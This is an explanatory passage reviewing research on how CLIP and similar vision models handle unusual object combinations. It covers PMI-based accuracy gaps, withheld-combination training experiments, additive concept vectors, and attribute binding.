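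Qu and Xie counted words in the captions of LAION-400M without checking the images. They paired the names of ImageNet classes with other words that can be pictured, and chose 200,000 pairs from across the PMI range, including some that never share a caption. They used a language model to write a caption for each pair and Flux.1-dev, an image generator, to turn the caption into an image. They then tested whether a ViT-B-32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object. For example, the model recognized a music speaker with a cable wrapped around its base, but classified a speaker with butter melting down it as a joystick.

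Accuracy rose with PMI (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. Qu and Xie also report this gap as a 30% relative difference, which implies accuracies of roughly 47% and 33%.

Qu and Xie almost certainly computed the correlation of 0.97 after averaging accuracy over groups of images with similar PMI, though they don't say so. CLIP is either right or wrong about a single image, so if its chance of being right rises steadily from 33% to 47%, the correlation across single images would be below 0.1. The high correlation shows that the trend is very regular, but the 14-point gap is a better guide to how much an unusual companion matters.

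Across four models trained on LAION-400M, the gap shrank slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

Qu and Xie acknowledge that Flux, which also learned from existing pictures, may draw unusual pairs badly, so CLIP could fail because the drawing is poor. They found the images realistic even for low-PMI pairs, but they also ran a second experiment that mostly avoids the problem. They took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a small generated object, without its background, at a random place in each. Each class got pasted objects from across the PMI range, which reduces the influence of easy and hard classes. The correlation was lower (r = 0.75) and the gap was 10 points. This experiment is the more convincing of the two because the object CLIP has to name comes from a real photograph.

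Training CLIP further on photographs edited in this way cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs. But it made almost no difference on the fully generated images, so CLIP may mainly have learned to ignore pasted objects. In a later version of the paper, *Worse Together*, Qu and Xie still call training on a broad range of PMI values a promising strategy.

They also tested LLaVA, which uses a CLIP image encoder to answer questions about images. On open-ended questions about ordinary photographs, it was 15 points more accurate when the words in the question and answer had high PMI than when they had low PMI. Some of this gap may arise because an answer that often appears with the question's words is easier to guess without looking at the picture.

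### Whether both findings can hold

The two studies gave CLIP different tasks. In Qu and Xie's test, each candidate caption names one object, so anything else in the picture is a distraction. In retrieval, the caption can name both objects, so an unusual second object also helps to identify the right photograph. An unfamiliar pairing might therefore make a giraffe harder to recognize without reducing recall much.

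The studies also divided combinations differently. The retrieval study split them into seen and unseen, which treats two rare objects that never appear together the same as two common ones. PMI accounts for how often each object occurs, so it distinguishes pairs that may be absent just because both objects are rare from pairs of common objects that appear together far less than chance would predict.

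For unseen pairs, PMI and sample frequency even run in opposite directions. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Qu and Xie add one to the count of every pair. If we ignore a further adjustment they make to the single-word counts, an unseen pair in a corpus of N captions has

PMI = log [ N / (f(a) × f(b)) ] = log [ N / f_avg² ]

where f_avg is the sample frequency from the retrieval study. The more common the two objects are, the lower the PMI of an unseen pair. If PMI were all that mattered, recall on unseen pairs should fall as sample frequency rises, yet Wiedemer and colleagues found that recall on unseen combinations rises. The benefit of knowing each object well probably outweighs the cost of an unusual pairing in retrieval. Undetected co-occurrences of common objects could also contribute to the rise.

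Both findings can be true. Even at the lowest PMI values, CLIP named the right object about a third of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. It can recognize objects in unusual combinations, but less reliably than in common ones, so the frequency of the individual objects does not fully explain its accuracy. Neither team fitted frequency and PMI together on the same test, so their relative importance is unknown.

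### Withholding combinations from training

Both studies tested models that had already been trained. Training one model with a combination and another without it is a cleaner test of whether its absence hurts performance. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) did this with classes and visual styles. They tested, for example, whether a CLIP model trained on photographs of cats and dogs and on sketches of cats can recognize a sketch of a dog.

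They kept the training sets at comparable sizes and tested every model on sketches of the same withheld classes:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| As above, plus sketches of other classes in the list of possible answers | 28.1% |
| As above, but with sketches only of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
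| Photographs, other styles, and sketches that include the withheld classes | 44.3% |

The model that scored 28.1% had seen the withheld classes in other styles and had seen sketches of other classes. Adding sketches of the withheld classes raised accuracy by 16 points. In the same comparison for clipart, the gain was 9 points.

Training on sketches of some classes gave slightly lower accuracy than training on no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the classes sketched in training. The fourth row supports this, since accuracy rose to 36.9% when those classes were removed from the possible answers. What a model learns from a partial set of combinations therefore depends on which combinations the set includes.

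These experiments combine an object with a style rather than with another object. But they show that CLIP sometimes handles a combination worse when it has seen only the separate parts in training than when it has seen the combination itself.

### Variety of combinations against amount of data

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) tested whether more training data helps image classifiers handle unseen combinations. The classifiers had to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape. Each property had n possible values, and each value appeared in only k combinations during training.

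With three values per property and two combinations per value, the classifiers were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen, but their accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits dropped by around 78% on unseen combinations of digit and colour. In a similar setting with one combination per value, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% with four times as many images. Adding more values or more combinations per value did help. Classifiers that had seen more than three quarters of the combinations reached over 90% accuracy on the rest in most of the datasets.

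With this much variety, the vectors inside the classifiers also came close to simple sums, so that the vector for a red cube was roughly a "red" vector plus a "cube" vector. If such sums are exact, a model can work out unseen combinations from very few examples:

blue ball = blue cube + red ball − red cube

On the right-hand side, "red" and "cube" cancel, leaving "blue" plus "ball". Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations per value are then enough for a linear classifier to classify all the others correctly. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

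The proof also assumes that the concept vectors are nearly all independent of one another. With n values per property, they must span 2n − 1 dimensions, so a 512-dimensional vector allows at most 256 values of each property. The seen combinations must also be linked through shared values, or nothing would cancel. The larger limitation is that two combinations per value are enough only if the model already represents combinations as sums of concept vectors, and the classifiers needed many combinations before their vectors took this form.

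CLIP partly represents combinations as sums of concept vectors, one for each property value. When Uselis and colleagues estimated these vectors from two combinations per value, CLIP did especially well on colours but worse on several other properties. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that, for properties with two values each, a model that generalizes reliably to all combinations under standard training must represent them as sums, with the vectors for different properties at right angles. They find that CLIP and two other families of vision models partly meet this condition, and that meeting it more closely correlates with higher accuracy on unseen combinations.

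### What balancing the concepts leaves out

Two studies of image-generating diffusion models suggest that balancing how often objects occur, as Wiedemer and colleagues recommended, does not by itself make up for missing combinations.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models on computer-rendered scenes. Uneven concept frequencies did little harm in simple two-object scenes, where accuracy on colours and positions stayed above 90%. The number of objects in a scene mattered more. But when the team withheld some combinations from training, accuracy on those combinations fell as more were withheld, even though the remaining ones were equally common. In a version with ten kinds of object and two objects per scene, the models often generated only one object when prompted for an unseen pair.

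In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), Sethi, Zeng and colleagues held the total number of images fixed and varied how many combinations of colour and shape they covered. More combinations raised accuracy on unseen ones, but more images of each combination did not consistently help. Accuracy on unseen combinations was near 40% when each shape appeared in about two colours, and 100% when each appeared in six or more.

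If CLIP behaves similarly, then when pictures of a rare object are added to the training data, what the object appears with matters as well as the number of pictures. A thousand more photographs of forks beside plates would balance the count for forks but would not show the model forks in other settings. This is only a suggestion about CLIP, because drawing an object is a different task from recognizing one and the training scenes were very simple.

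### Which colour belongs to which object

Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object, for example that the cube is red and the sphere blue. A plain sum of concept vectors cannot do this:

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

The total for a red cube and a blue sphere is the same as the total for a blue cube and a red sphere. A representation that makes new combinations easy to recognize can therefore lose track of which color goes with which shape.

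Peng and colleagues tested binding on synthetic images, which they sorted by whether the model had seen all, some or none of the bindings in training. Accuracy fell at each step from fully seen to fully unseen for all nine CLIP backbones (the underlying networks) they examined. They found broadly the same drop, with noisier results, on two existing benchmarks, BiVLC and VisMin. For these, they used overlap with COCO captions to estimate which bindings were familiar.

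In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects is close to the sum of a vector for each object. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gives a vector that matches the scene with that replacement made. Each object's vector also contains some information about which concepts belong together, beyond the sum of the vectors for its separate concepts. A simple classifier trained on the image vectors alone can recover which colour goes with which shape, but CLIP's usual method of comparing images with captions often fails to.

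Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP forms these object vectors by a general rule. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested the predictions on scenes made entirely of new colour-shape combinations. The predicted vectors usually gave the right colours and shapes, with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the combinations. But the predicted image vectors gave the right pairings at most 20% of the time. CLIP therefore seems to encode each pairing more or less separately. Its image and text encoders may then encode a new pairing differently, which would explain why images and captions fail to match.

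The same team showed that models of this general type can learn binding. They trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes represented as sequences of symbols. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them in training to bind new ones reliably. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen rose from 30% to 40%. Further experiments with images gave similar results.

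The vectors of the successful models fit a formula that multiplies concepts as well as adding them. A toy example with single numbers shows why multiplication helps. Let red be 1, blue 2, cube 3 and sphere 5. Adding all four numbers gives 11 for both scenes above, but multiplying each colour by its shape before adding gives 1×3 + 2×5 = 13 for the red cube and blue sphere, and 2×3 + 1×5 = 11 for the blue cube and red sphere.

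These results fit the doubts of Wiedemer and colleagues about how predictably performance scales in such scenes. They do not test this scaling directly, because Uselis and colleagues did not relate CLIP's binding errors to how often it had seen each object or attribute. But the small models learned to bind only after seeing a large share of the possible combinations, and web data probably contain a much smaller share. The 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues found that most of the adjective-noun pairs it examined never occur in the captions of LAION-400M. Some of those pairs make little sense, such as "electric cheese", but plausible ones such as "melted apple" are also rare or absent.
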